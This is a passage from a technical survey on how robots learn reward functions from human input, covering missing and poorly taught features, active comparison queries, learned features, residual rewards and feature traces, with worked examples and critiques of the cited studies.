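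- For well-taught features, it keeps the mean and the uncertainty.
- For poorly taught features, it makes the prior flat, so that only the comparisons determine the weights.
- For irrelevant features, it shrinks the weights toward zero.

A language model's answers set the strength of the shrinkage. The researchers ask the model ten times whether a feature matters, and a more lopsided split in the answers pulls the weight more strongly toward zero. If the typical well-taught weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 and eight of the ten answers are that the apple is irrelevant, the weight on the apple gets a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.22.

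Like the method of Biyik and colleagues, this one picks the pair of trajectories with the highest mutual information, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the weights. Suppose β = 1, the robot knows the laptop weight, and the weight on distance to the person is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. If two trajectories differ by 6 in distance to the person and in nothing else, the two weights predict opposite answers, each with 95% probability. The answer gives about 0.72 bits of information out of a possible 1. If the trajectories differ only in distance to the laptop, the answer gives no information. The changed prior therefore leads the robot to ask about the poorly taught features without any special rule.

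The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one where the arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and poorly taught features, the new prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard approach after five comparisons and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest difference, 30.8%, came after four comparisons in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

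Shrinking only the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests much of the benefit comes from discarding misleading evidence about the poorly taught ones. But if the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one, it discards what it learned about that feature from the demonstrations and has to learn it again from comparisons.

### Why questions about one feature distort the balance

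The robot can also name the poorly taught features before each comparison and ask the person to focus on them. It then models the person's answer with β set to zero for all other features. This makes the choice easier to interpret, but the choice doesn't show how the named features trade off against the rest.

This causes a problem because the robot limits the length of its weight vector to one. The weight on the named feature starts near zero and grows as answers come in, which lowers the maximum for the other weights. Suppose the true weights on the laptop and the person are 0.8 and 0.6. If the robot's estimate for the person rises to 0.9, the laptop weight can be at most 0.44. The robot would not learn that the laptop weight has become too small by asking more questions about the person alone. It needs comparisons in which getting farther from the person means getting closer to the laptop,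 and in which the person answering considers both distances.

*Asking Smarter Questions* reports this effect in its simulations. When one feature was poorly taught, the new prior combined with explanations reached its best score after a few comparisons and then got worse. Adding explanations to the standard approach lowered its final scores, even when the explanations named the right features. The paper suggests widening the person's focus as the robot learns more, but does not test this.

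In a study with 12 people, the new prior and the explanations each improved normalized reward after ten comparisons (p < 0.001 for each), and using both helped more than their separate effects combined (p = 0.002). Each worked about equally well alone. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants did not significantly prefer having explanations, and some disliked having to focus on one feature.

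Explanations helped real people, which seems to conflict with the simulations. One likely reason is that the simulated people weighed every feature correctly without help, which is hard for a real person watching two trajectories. Ten comparisons may also have been too few for the distortion to outweigh the benefit of explanations.

As in the earlier study, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis. They also simulated the initial demonstrations and told participants what to value. The study therefore shows that people can answer targeted questions well, but not that the robot can work out what to ask about from a real person's demonstrations. Participants reported much less physical effort than those who gave new demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7 out of 100), but the difference in overall workload was not significant.

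### Both methods need the feature on the list

Neither the variance test nor the comparisons can detect a missing feature, because both work only with the features on the list.

A missing feature can even make the variance test flag the wrong feature. If a person concentrates on keeping the cup away from a child's drawing, and the robot has no feature for the drawing, the cup's distance from the laptop may vary widely. The robot would then ask about the laptop, and even perfect demonstrations about the laptop would not stop it from carrying coffee over the drawing. A low β̂ for the original demonstrations could be a warning sign, because a missing feature often lowers β̂, while a poorly taught one leaves it high. Neither paper combines the two tests.

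The language model's filter can also turn a listed feature into a missing one. It predicts what a typical person would consider necessary, and the researchers count the bowl on the table as irrelevant. Someone who does care about the bowl, perhaps because it is an heirloom, would never be asked about it.

Even a listed feature may not measure quite what the person cares about. The researchers ran the learned rewards on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. The stove feature measured the distance to the center of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the edge of the stove and still score well. More comparisons could change that feature's weight, but not the point from which it measured distance.

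## Building features from demonstrations, comparisons and similarity judgements

After a robot concludes that a feature is missing, the easiest approach for the person is to let the robot build it from broader input, such as demonstrations, comparisons or the options the person tries out. The person never has to name the feature or show it in isolation, but the robot has to infer what they had in mind from indirect evidence.

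### Growing features from demonstrations

The oldest of these methods look at where the robot's best path departs from the person's. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2007), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, search for a feature that tells the two paths apart. With their costs converted to rewards, each round has five steps:

1. Fit weights to the current features.
2. Plan the best path under the resulting reward plus a bonus of 1 for every place off the demonstrated path. Because of the bonus, the demonstrated path has to win by a margin.
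3. Label the places on the demonstrated path +1 and those on the planned path −1.
4. Train a small decision tree to predict the label from the base features, which are the raw measurements available at every place.
5. Apply the tree to every place on every map, add its output to the feature list, and start again.

In one experiment, a person drew paths on an overhead photograph of outdoor terrain. The base features were the gray level of each pixel, five blurred copies of the image and a constant. The linear method learned little from these features and planned almost straight paths. The boosted method, using decision trees with ten leaves, followed the person's choices much better on a new image. The first feature it built mainly detected roads, although nobody had specified that roads mattered.

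Another experiment used 301 examples from an operator who steered a large robot across rough terrain. The robot started with features and settings that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. After a few rounds of boosting, its paths were closer to the operator's than the engineered system's paths were. In one case, the engineered system went through dense woods, while the learned reward kept the robot on the trail.

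A tree that only has to separate two paths can pick up anything that happens to differ between them. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider all states instead. Their method starts from a large collection of simple components, such as "the car is in the right lane", and combines them in a loop:

1. Fit a reward. The robot gives every state a number such that the demonstrated actions come out best, and keeps these numbers as close as it can to a weighted sum of its current features.
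2. Find where the weighted sum fails. These are groups of states that the current features treat alike but that need different numbers.
3. Split those groups. A regression tree picks the components that best separate high numbers from low ones. Each leaf of the tree becomes a feature that equals 1 for the states in the leaf and 0 elsewhere.
4. Repeat with the new features.

Suppose a robot's only feature is "near the laptop", and a person carries full cups around the laptop but empty cups over it. If fitting the demonstrations requires a reward of −2 near the laptop with a full cup and 0 with an empty one, the closest single value is −1, which is wrong by 1 in both cases. The tree then splits on the component "the cup is full", which gives the robot the feature "near the laptop and the cup is full". Every new feature is a logical conjunction like this, so a designer can read it.

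Levine and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated highway. A lawful driver avoided speeding in the right lane, and an outlaw sped except near police cars. These are the results for the lawful driver:

| Method | Mispredicted actions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | 0% | 2.41 |
| Conjunctions | 22.9% | 2.31 |
| Boosting, started from one relevant feature | 24.1% | 2.41 |
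| Boosting | 27.2% | 1.07 |
| Linear reward without new features | 27.0% | 1.07 |

Boosting did no better than the linear reward because it cannot discard irrelevant features, and many of the supplied features were irrelevant. Starting it from one relevant feature nearly closed the gap in mispredictions, but the learned driver still sped in the right lane at times. A reward can predict most actions and still lack an important combination of features. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the winning method and uses that paper's own test environment, which suits conjunctions well.

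Neither method keeps track of other features that would have explained the demonstrations equally well. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the features and the weights together:

P(features, θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | features, θ) P(features, θ)

The features are again conjunctions of predefined components, and the method does not fix their number in advance. If the desk lamp was on whenever the cup was full, "near the laptop and the cup is full" and "near the laptop and the lamp is on" would fit the demonstrations equally well, and the posterior could include both. Choi and Kim report that the method recovered important aspects of the reward in synthetic tasks and predicted taxi drivers' routes with high accuracy.

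All three methods can combine existing measurements into a missing feature, but they cannot make up for a missing sensor. According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu and colleagues), the conjunction method does not suit continuous states and needs hand-designed components. Boosting handles continuous states but does much worse than later methods when the demonstrators are not experts. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011) replaced the conjunction method's trees with a smooth nonlinear reward. This method also learns how relevant each feature is and tolerates imperfect demonstrations, but it still needs a list of features as input.

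### A neural feature learned from comparisons

A neural network can build a feature that no conjunction of yes-or-no components would express. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, keep the designer's features and add one learned feature:

R(τ) = θ_known·Φ_known(τ) + θ_new Φ_new(τ)

They show a person two ways for a car to drive past another vehicle and ask which one the person prefers. The network and the weights train on the same loss, summed over the answers:

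loss = −Σ ln P(the person's answer)

P is the logistic form of the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The loss falls when the new feature raises the reward of the motions the person chose.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, then 75 test questions that were the same for everyone. The four known features measured lane keeping, speed, heading and distance from the other car. Adding the learned feature improved the reward's predictions of the test answers for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the known features already predicted best. That driver's best path under the new reward was also the only unsafe one in the study.

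These gains do not show that the network found a missing property, because the known features already used all of its inputs: the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. The network mostly improved how the reward varied with those inputs. For one driver, the new feature peaked sharply at straight ahead, while the designer's heading feature fell off gradually. The network could not distinguish being ahead of the other car from being behind it, because distance is the same in both cases. After Katz and colleagues added an input that changes sign between the two, the same driver turned out to prefer being in front.

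The questions also limited what the network could learn. Katz and colleagues generated each pair by planning the best trajectories for two weightings of the known features. This avoided absurd choices, such as one between repeated crashes and driving backward off the road, but properties outside the known features varied only by accident. They suggest alternating between learning features and choosing questions, so that later questions could test the new feature.

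The learned feature mixed heading, lane position and collision avoidance, which also makes the other weights hard to interpret. A reward of 0.6 × heading + 0.8 × new is identical to 0.2 × heading + 0.8 × (new + 0.5 × heading). If the network can represent both versions of the new feature, no answer can distinguish them, and the weight on heading could be 0.6 or 0.2.

### Asking which two motions are alike

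A person's preferences in one task reveal little about features that do not matter in that task. Someone who is worried about the laptop today may ignore the height of the cup, so a robot that learns features from their preferences may not learn to represent height. To avoid this, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. Two trajectories should seem similar if they match on everything the person pays attention to, even if the arm moves quite differently.

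A network maps each trajectory to a short list of numbers Φ(τ), which serve as the new features. The distance between two trajectories is d(τ, τ′) = ‖Φ(τ) − Φ(τ′)‖². If the person says that τ₁ and τ₂ are the similar pair and τ₃ is the odd one out, the loss is

max(0, d(τ₁, τ₂) − d(τ₁, τ₃) + m) + max(0, d(τ₂, τ₁) − d(τ₂, τ₃) + m)

The margin m sets how much farther away the odd one out has to be. Suppose a single learned feature has values of 0.1 and 0.3 for the similar pair and 0.9 for the odd one out, and m = 0.5. The squared distance is 0.04 between the similar pair, and 0.64 and 0.36 from each of them to the odd one out. The first loss term is zero, and the second is 0.04 − 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.18, so training moves the trajectory at 0.3 away from the one at 0.9 and toward the one at 0.1.

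Bobu and colleagues tested learning features from similarity questions with simulated people who cared about four features. The network received only raw states, which for a robot arm came to 2,037 numbers per trajectory. They compared the resulting features with three alternatives: features trained on the same number of preference questions, features trained to reconstruct the trajectories without human input, and features from a network with random weights. In a small grid world, 100 similarity questions beat all three. On the arm, 100 questions gave results no better than random, but with 1,000 the method predicted the true features and new preferences better than every alternative.

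The random network often did better than features trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference training picks up properties that merely correlate with what people chose, and that a representation biased in this way is worse than none. This is the absorbed-credit problem again, but here it affects the features themselves and therefore every reward the robot later builds on them.

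Ten people, most with technical backgrounds, then answered 100 similarity questions each about a simulated arm. The features trained on their pooled answers predicted the true features about twice as well as random ones (p < 0.0001). They also improved predictions of people's preferences (p = 0.025), including the preferences of a person whose similarity answers were not used in training (p = 0.043). These effects were much smaller than with simulated people. Some participants found it hard to judge similarity when two features changed at once, and others changed their minds when they viewed the scene from another angle.

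The study by Bobu and colleagues does not show that similarity questions can reveal a feature nobody has thought of. It used only two features, distance to the table and distance to the laptop, and the researchers described both to participants beforehand. They acknowledge that they "almost 'engineered'" what people paid attention to.

### Learning from what people try out

Similarity questions are extra work for people, because answering them does not get the robot's task done. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, instead record which options people try while customizing a robot. Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps find lost items. For each signal they chose a video, a sound and a head movement from lists of up to 100 options at a time, and could test any option on the robot. They each tried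 about 73 options and spent about 9 seconds on each one, whereas choosing a favorite from a set of three took 27 seconds.

The loss is the same as for similarity questions, but the robot forms the triplets itself. It draws two options from those a person tried and one from those they ignored, or the reverse, and treats the two from the same group as similar. This signal is crude because two sounds count as similar even if the person ignored one for being shrill and the other for being dull. People also tried many options only to find out what the robot could do. The method relies on these errors averaging out over many people.

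To test the features, Dennler and colleagues had 42 other people rank sets of five behaviors. They then fitted linear rewards to the rankings and measured how well the fitted weights aligned with each person's favorite behavior. They repeated this for three types of signal and five numbers of features, from 8 to 128. A method that used the exploration data performed best in 13 of the 15 combinations.

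That count somewhat overstates how well the exploration data worked. Three of the seven methods in the comparison used these data, and two of the three also trained the network to reconstruct the behaviors. The exploration loss alone was best in only one case. For head movements, a random network predicted people's choices as well as the best trained ones when the reward was a neural network. Even the best scores were low, between 0.18 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. However, the data take almost no extra effort to collect, and the features did transfer to new people. People may provide little new data once they know a robot well, because they then have little reason to explore.

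### A residual added to an existing reward

The robot can also leave its features alone and learn a correction to the whole reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write the reward for taking action a in state s as

r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

Here r⁰ is a fixed prior reward that a designer wrote, a language model generated or the robot learned from demonstrations. The residual r′ is a neural network trained on judgements of which of two short clips is better, with the same kind of loss as the neural driving feature.

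In the cup example, r⁰ could be the robot's existing weighted sum. The residual could then learn to be low near the person's body without anyone defining a feature for distance to people. Cao and colleagues did not test this case, but their walking tasks are similar. The prior there rewards only an upright torso, so the residual has to learn all of the reward for moving forward. In simulated arm tasks, a prior that rewards only bringing the hand to the object also leaves out part of the goal. Robots trained on priors alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while adding the residual to this incomplete prior raised success to 100%.

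The residual r′ can repair a prior with the wrong sign, because it receives the value of r⁰ as an input and can learn that lower is better. But Cao and colleagues restrict r′ to between −1 and 1, so it cannot reverse the order of two states whose priors differ by more than 2. They rescale large priors for this reason, though the effect of a missing feature that matters far more than the known ones could still exceed the range.

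The method also needs more answers than a person at home is likely to give. The standard arm experiments used 5,000, all from a program that knew the true reward. With 500, robots with a designer's or a language model's prior still succeeded at least 85% of the time, compared with less than 60% for a leading method without a prior. A robot with a designer's prior succeeded at pressing a button 98.8% of the time when 10% of the answers were wrong, but only 46% of the time when 15% were wrong. When five volunteers gave 400 answers to teach a robot to open a window, it learned faster with a prior than without one.

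A residual repairs behavior in one task but gives the robot nothing it can reuse in others. If the robot learns through a residual to avoid a person's body while carrying coffee, it still has no separate feature for distance from the body that it could weight differently when handing over a towel.

### Features whose importance depends on context

Sometimes the listed feature is right but its importance depends on something else. A robot should keep away from a hot stove, but its distance from a cold one hardly matters. A linear reward gives stove distance the same weight in both cases, so input about a hot stove and a cold one seems contradictory. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, handle this by passing each feature through a network that also sees the full state:

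φ′_i(s) = f_i(φ_i(s), s)

The result is called a calibrated feature, and the reward is a weighted sum of calibrated features. For the stove, f could be 1 − h(1 − φ), where φ is the distance and h is the heat, both scaled from 0 to 1. When h = 0, f is 1 at every position, and when h = 1, f equals the distance.

To learn f_i, the robot shows the person two states and asks which one better respects feature i, for example distance from the stove. The person can also answer that there is no difference. The probability of an answer is a logistic function of the difference in φ′_i. The loss is again the negative log-probability, with extra weight on ties because they show where a feature should have no effect, such as near a cold stove.

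This method requires more of the person than the others do, because the person has to know which listed feature to judge. But they never have to name the condition that changes its importance. In the simulations, the network had to find that condition among 23 numbers describing the arm and the scene. With one context-dependent feature, the method predicted preferences up to 15% more accurately than networks trained on several tasks at once, when both had only 5 to 10 preference answers for the new task. It had the advantage of being given the feature to ask about, and its lead narrowed when all three features depended on context.

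Twelve people then taught a robot how its distance from a person should depend on a utensil's sharpness, and how its distance from a stove should depend on the stove's heat. After only 25 questions, they rated the calibrated features as closer to what they wanted than the original ones, and ratings leveled off between 50 and 100 questions. Six people wanted much the same relationship for distance to a person, while the other six described five different variants, so a designer who wrote one rule for everyone would have got it wrong for many of them. In the simulations, where heat and fullness varied continuously, the features failed in some cases, such as by still treating distance from a cold stove as relevant.

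### Why the new feature may be wrong or unreadable

In all these methods except the questions about a single named feature, the person's input reflects everything they care about at once, so it does not fully determine the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues give the example of someone who demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop. The person may also have kept the cup upright, and the path around the laptop is curved. Clearance, uprightness and curvature might then each distinguish the demonstration equally well from a robot's straight path over the laptop with the cup tilted. A boosted tree would pick one of them, and a neural feature could blend all three. Any of these features would raise β̂ for that demonstration, so the robot's confidence would recover even if it had learned to reward curved paths.

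More data helps only if the candidate features differ in it. Similarity questions have an advantage here because they use random trajectories, which vary more than demonstrations do. But each answer provides little information, at most 1.6 bits, because there are only three possible answers.

Even a network that has captured the right features may not keep them separate. The similarity loss depends only on distances in feature space, which don't change when the space is rotated. Suppose the person attends to table distance t and laptop distance l. The features (t + l)/√2 and (t − l)/√2 give exactly the same loss as t and l. A reward with weights of 0.8 on t and 0.6 on l then has weights of 0.99 and 0.14 on the learned features. The robot behaves the same, but a designer can no longer check whether laptop distance has enough weight.

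Dennler and colleagues propose explaining learned features by showing the known behavior closest to a new one. They measured how close the nearest examples were, but did not test whether people could tell from these examples what a feature represented. Levine and colleagues' conjunctions are much easier to read, but only because someone first wrote the readable components they combine.

An unreadable feature is also hard to correct. If the robot has blended clearance with curvature, the person cannot tell it to drop the curvature, and further demonstrations around the laptop will probably contain both. To separate them, the robot needs input in which clearance changes independently of the other candidate features, such as several movements away from the laptop in different directions and with the cup at different angles. A person can provide this deliberately, but only if the robot asks about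 the feature instead of the task.

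## Teaching a missing feature with feature traces

A robot can ask about a feature directly by having a person demonstrate only that feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, proposed a type of input for this called the feature trace. In 2022, Bobu and colleagues extended the method to robots that start with no features.

To teach the robot about a laptop, the person places the robot's hand directly above it and moves the arm away until the distance feels safe. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. The robot assumes that the feature is strongest at the start of each movement and decreases toward the end without ever rising. Each movement is a feature trace, a sequence of states s_0, s_1, …, s_n with φ(s_0) ≥ φ(s_1) ≥ … ≥ φ(s_n).

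What falls along these traces is nearness to the laptop, which Bobu and colleagues define as

φ(s) = max(0, 0.3 − d)

where d is the horizontal distance in meters between the hand and the laptop. This is much like the clearance feature from the coffee example with its sign reversed, so a robot that should avoid the laptop has to give it a negative weight. The traces do not determine that weight, or even its sign. Someone who wanted the arm to hover over the laptop would give the same traces. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists feature traces as a purely supplementary kind of feedback: the robot needs some other input, such as corrections, before it can use the new feature in a reward.

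### Why not labels or another demonstration

To teach φ with a trace, a person only needs to know which way to move the arm so that the feature falls, not whether a position deserves 0.6 or 0.7. Asking the person for φ's value in many different states and fitting a network to the answers would take a very large number of labels, and people are unreliable when they have to put numbers on their preferences.

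In a feature trace, only the missing feature has to follow a pattern, and the others can vary freely. Another demonstration would be just as easy to give, but it would again mix the missing feature with everything else the person cares about.

A good demonstration avoids the states where the missing feature is strongest, so the robot never sees the cup above the laptop. A feature trace starts in one of those states. It also orders the individual states along the way by the feature's value, whereas a demonstration is evidence about the total reward of a whole trajectory.

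### The two losses

A neural network takes the raw state, for example the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects on the table, and returns a single nonnegative number φ(s). Bobu and colleagues train it on pairs of states, using the same logistic form as for comparisons:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the probability that s has more of the feature than s′. Within a trace, every earlier state should have more than every later one. The ordering loss is therefore

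L_order = −Σ ln P(s ≻ s′)

summed over all pairs in which s comes before s′ in the same trace. If the network gives the earlier state a value of 0.9 and the later one 0.4, then P is 0.62 and the pair adds 0.47 to the loss. With the values swapped, the pair would add 0.97.

The ordering loss never compares states from different traces. The network could satisfy it with values that fall from 5 to 4 on the left of the laptop and from 2 to 1 on the right, and the robot would then avoid the left side far more than the right. The equivalence loss ties the traces together:

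L_equal = −Σ [ln P(s ≻ s′) + ln P(s′ ≻ s)]

This sum runs over all pairs of starting states and all pairs of end states. Each term is smallest, at 1.39, when the network gives both states the same value and P = 0.5. Two starting states with values of 0.9 and 0.4 would add 1.45. Bobu and colleagues also tried penalizing the squared difference between the two values, but this worked less well. The full loss is L_order + λ L_equal.

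Ten feature traces of 11 states each produce 640 pairs. Each trace contains 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 ordered pairs, which gives 550 across the ten traces. Pairing the ten starts with each other adds 45, and pairing the ten ends adds another 45. These pairs are not all independent, because ten comparisons between neighboring states fix the order of a trace and so determine the trace's other 45 comparisons.

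Longer traces add ordered pairs but no equivalence pairs, which shifts the balance between the two losses. With 31 states per trace, about the average in the experiments, ten traces give 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 equivalence pairs. Training could then produce a feature whose starting values differ widely between traces. To counter this, Bobu and colleagues add extra copies of the equivalence pairs and set λ to 10. They also rescale the feature using its smallest and largest values in the training data, so that its weight is comparable to those of other features.

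The order of the states does not determine how quickly the feature changes between its two ends. A nearness feature that drops sharply in the first 10 cm and slowly afterwards orders the states the same way as one that drops evenly. The network fills in the shape of this curve, which affects how long a detour the robot will accept to gain a few more centimeters of distance.

### Starts and ends that are neither high nor low

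The equivalence loss assumes that every trace starts at the feature's maximum and ends at its minimum, which is awkward for some features. Suppose the arm should not pass over either of two objects and should also avoid the gap between them, though less strictly. A trace that begins in the gap then starts at an intermediate value rather than the maximum.

The person can therefore attach a relative value to the start, v_0, and to the end, v_n, by giving a percentage of the feature's range. The defaults are v_0 = 1 and v_n = 0. Before comparing two starts, the robot raises each one by the amount it should fall short of the maximum:

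adjusted start = φ(s_0) + (1 − v_0) × range

adjusted end = φ(s_n) − v_n × range

If the range is 1 and the person says the gap is worth 60%, the robot adds 0.4 to that start's value. The adjusted value then matches the values of the other starts when φ in the gap is 0.4 below the maximum, which is what the person meant. This brings back some numerical labeling, but only for one or two states per trace.

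### From an unexplained push to a new weight

In the online version, the robot already has some features and is carrying out a task when the person pushes it. Bobu and colleagues combine the confidence estimate β̂ with feature traces in a loop:

1. The robot records the push and computes β̂ from its first moment.
2. If β̂ is at or above a threshold ε, the robot updates its weights as usual and carries on.
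3. If β̂ is below ε, the robot pauses and asks the person for feature traces.
4. It trains the new feature and adds it to the feature set with a weight of zero.
5. It returns to the original push, works out how that push changed the new feature, and updates the weight.
6. It replans, moves the arm back to where it was before the teaching began, and resumes the task.

The new feature starts with a weight of zero, so the traces alone don't change the robot's behavior. The robot uses the person's original push to learn whether the feature is good or bad, so the person doesn't have to push again. It applies the one-feature rule and updates only the new feature's weight.

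In the two-path example, suppose the robot has no laptop feature, so it considers only efficiency and plans to go straight over the laptop. The person pushes it onto the detour and then teaches it a feature for nearness to the laptop, which totals 4 on the straight path and 1 on the detour. With a step size of 0.2, the weight on nearness becomes 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 4) = −0.6. The straight path now scores −2 − 2.4 = −4.4 and the detour scores −3 − 0.6 = −3.6, so the robot takes the detour.

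The threshold is the weakest part of this loop. Bobu and colleagues set ε to 0.1 without much tuning. But β̂ depends on the effort penalty λ and on how hard the person pushes, so the gated update compares it with labeled examples instead of a fixed number. With seven joints and λ = 1, β̂ falls below 0.1 only if the wasted part of the push, ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖², exceeds 35. A push with ‖u‖² = 10 could not trigger a request, even if no known feature explained any of it. The experiments measure the quality of the features and rewards but not how often the robot asks at the right moment.

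The robot also does not ask for feature traces if a feature it already has seems to explain the person's behavior. When Bobu and colleagues had 12 people demonstrate keeping a cup away from their bodies, some of the paths also stayed well clear of a laptop. From one such path, a robot with no feature for distance to people inferred with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop.

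### The sign of the printed update

The calculation above adds the change in the feature, but Bobu and colleagues print the update with a minus sign:

θ′ = θ − α(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

The minus sign in the update does not fit their own definitions, because they call θ·Φ a reward and give trajectories with a higher θ·Φ a higher probability. Losey and colleagues use that convention and derive the update with a plus sign. The minus sign is correct when θ·Φ is a cost, as in Bobu and colleagues' earlier work on confidence.

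With the minus sign, the weight on nearness in the example becomes +0.6. This is correct for a cost, but as a reward it gives the straight path a score of 0.4 and the detour −2.4, so the push would strengthen the robot's preference for passing over the laptop.

The offline update has the same problem, because Bobu and colleagues derive the gradient that makes the demonstrations more likely and then subtract it. This is probably only a notational error, since the learned rewards in the experiments came close to the true ones. The true weights in the online experiments, such as +10 on nearness to the laptop, also make sense only as costs. Anyone who implements the method from the formulas will need to choose one convention and change the signs to match.

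### Teaching every feature before the task

The offline version starts from an empty feature set. The person teaches the features one at a time, each with its own traces, and then gives a few demonstrations of the whole task. The robot uses the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues to fit the feature weights to these demonstrations.

In the offline version, the robot does not need to detect missing features, so it does not use the threshold. But the person has to think of every relevant feature in advance, which designers could not be relied on to do. The online version requires less foresight because the robot's mistakes remind the person of features they forgot. A robot could use the offline version for the features the person can think of in advance and the online version for the rest.

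### How many traces six features took

Bobu and colleagues first tested the features on their own, without a reward. An expert, meaning someone who knew how the algorithm worked, taught a real seven-joint arm six features:

| Feature | Where it is high | How the expert moved the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Table | High above the table | From a height down to the table |
| Coffee | Cup upside down | From upside down to upright |
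| Laptop | Within 0.3 m of the laptop, measured horizontally | From above the laptop outward |
| Laptop in a new place | The same, at a position not used in training | The same, with the laptop in various places |
| Distance to a person | Near the person, especially in front of them | Far away in front, less far to the sides |
| Between objects | Above two objects and, less so, between them | Outward from each object and from the gap |

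The expert recorded 20 traces for most features and 40 each for the new laptop position and for "between objects". The researchers drew random subsets of the traces, trained a small network on each subset, and compared each network's output with the true feature in 10,000 states from across the arm's reach. Many of those states were far from any trace. They divided each network's squared error by that of an untrained network, so a score of 1 means training did not reduce the error.

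The learned features were much better than untrained ones (F(1,113) = 372.0, p < 0.0001), and error fell with more traces (F(8,526) = 21.1, p < 0.0001). Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The "between objects" feature needed more, and even then the network learned only its rough shape.

The main results depend on the researchers' choice to give the network either the positions of the arm's joints and the objects or the orientation of the hand, depending on the feature. The full raw state had 27 coordinates for the positions and nine numbers for the orientation. When the arm moves away from a laptop, most of these numbers change together, so a network trained on only a few traces can learn to rely on the wrong ones.

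When the researchers gave the network all 36 numbers, the features for distance to a person and for the new laptop position became significantly worse. They also tried letting the robot choose between positions and orientation as the input by training on half the traces and testing on the other half. The robot chose correctly about 85% of the time, and a wrong choice made the feature worse. The network also learned the finer shape of the "between objects" feature when it received only the nine coordinates that feature requires. So a missing feature is easier to teach if someone already knows which measurements it depends on.

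### Teaching by people who did not know the method

Twelve people from a university campus, all with technical backgrounds, taught features to a simulated arm. The pandemic ruled out using a real arm, so they dragged the simulated one with a mouse. They watched a video, practiced on one feature and saw how well the robot had learned it. Then they gave ten traces for each of three features: table, laptop and distance to a person.

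The 12 participants taught features that were far closer to the true ones than untrained features were (p < 0.0001). These did not differ significantly from features the researchers taught in the same simulator (p = 0.0964), but with so few participants this is weak evidence that the two sets were equally good. Bobu and colleagues expect novices to do somewhat worse.

Participants generally thought they had taught successfully and understood how their traces affected the feature. The evidence that they found the teaching effortless was weaker, and several blamed the mouse. Those who did better than average on all three features were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results (p = 0.001). People may therefore have some sense of whether their traces were good, which would help a robot decide whether to ask for more.

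Researchers outside the group that invented the method have also made it work. In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) taught the same three features to a different arm, either by moving the real robot or by moving a virtual copy through a headset. They recorded 20 traces per feature and trained on random sets of ten. Errors were similar for the real and virtual robots, except that the laptop feature had lower errors with the headset, which displayed a translucent column above the laptop to show where to start. The researchers tested the interface by giving all the traces themselves, so the results don't show how well ordinary users would do.

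### Comparison with deep inverse reinforcement learning

A better feature is useful only if it improves the reward, so Bobu and colleagues compared the rewards learned by their method with those from deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural-network reward on demonstrations alone. They rescaled each learned reward and the true reward to run from 0 to 1, then measured how far apart they were across the robot arm's reach.

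| What the robot had to learn | Who taught the features | Error in the reward, compared with deep inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert, real arm | Lower (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001) |
| One missing feature | Novices, simulated arm | Lower (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001) |
| All features | Expert, real arm | Lower (F(1,535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001) |
| All features | Novices, simulated arm | No significant difference |

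In the tests with one missing feature, the robot already had two others, one of which was irrelevant. The missing feature was the laptop, the table or the distance to a person. The deep network received the two known features and up to ten demonstrations that the researchers designed to be informative. The feature-trace method received up to ten traces and some corrections. A demonstration had 61 states on average and a trace had 31, so the deep network received about twice as many states.

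The reward built with feature traces was closer to the true reward at every amount of data, and it improved steadily as the number of traces grew. The deep network did not improve consistently as the number of demonstrations rose from one to ten, and its results depended heavily on which demonstrations it received. When the researchers planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, the paths planned with the feature-trace reward had higher true reward (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001).

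The expert results are less certain than their small p-values suggest. Each test used repeated random subsets of one set of traces and one set of demonstrations, so the p-values show that the outcome did not depend on which subset the researchers drew, but not how much it would vary between teachers. Ten demonstrations are also very few for a deep network, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the network's sensitivity to the demonstrations might disappear with more data. The comparison therefore supports using feature traces when a person will give only ten examples, but it doesn't extend to a company that can collect thousands.

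The novices' result is more convincing in one respect, because the comparison favored the deep network. The novices taught features through awkward mouse movements, while the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on a real arm. Feature traces still produced the better reward when only one feature was missing. However, an expert provided the corrections that set the weights, so no novice taught a complete reward.

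### Where the offline results were unclear

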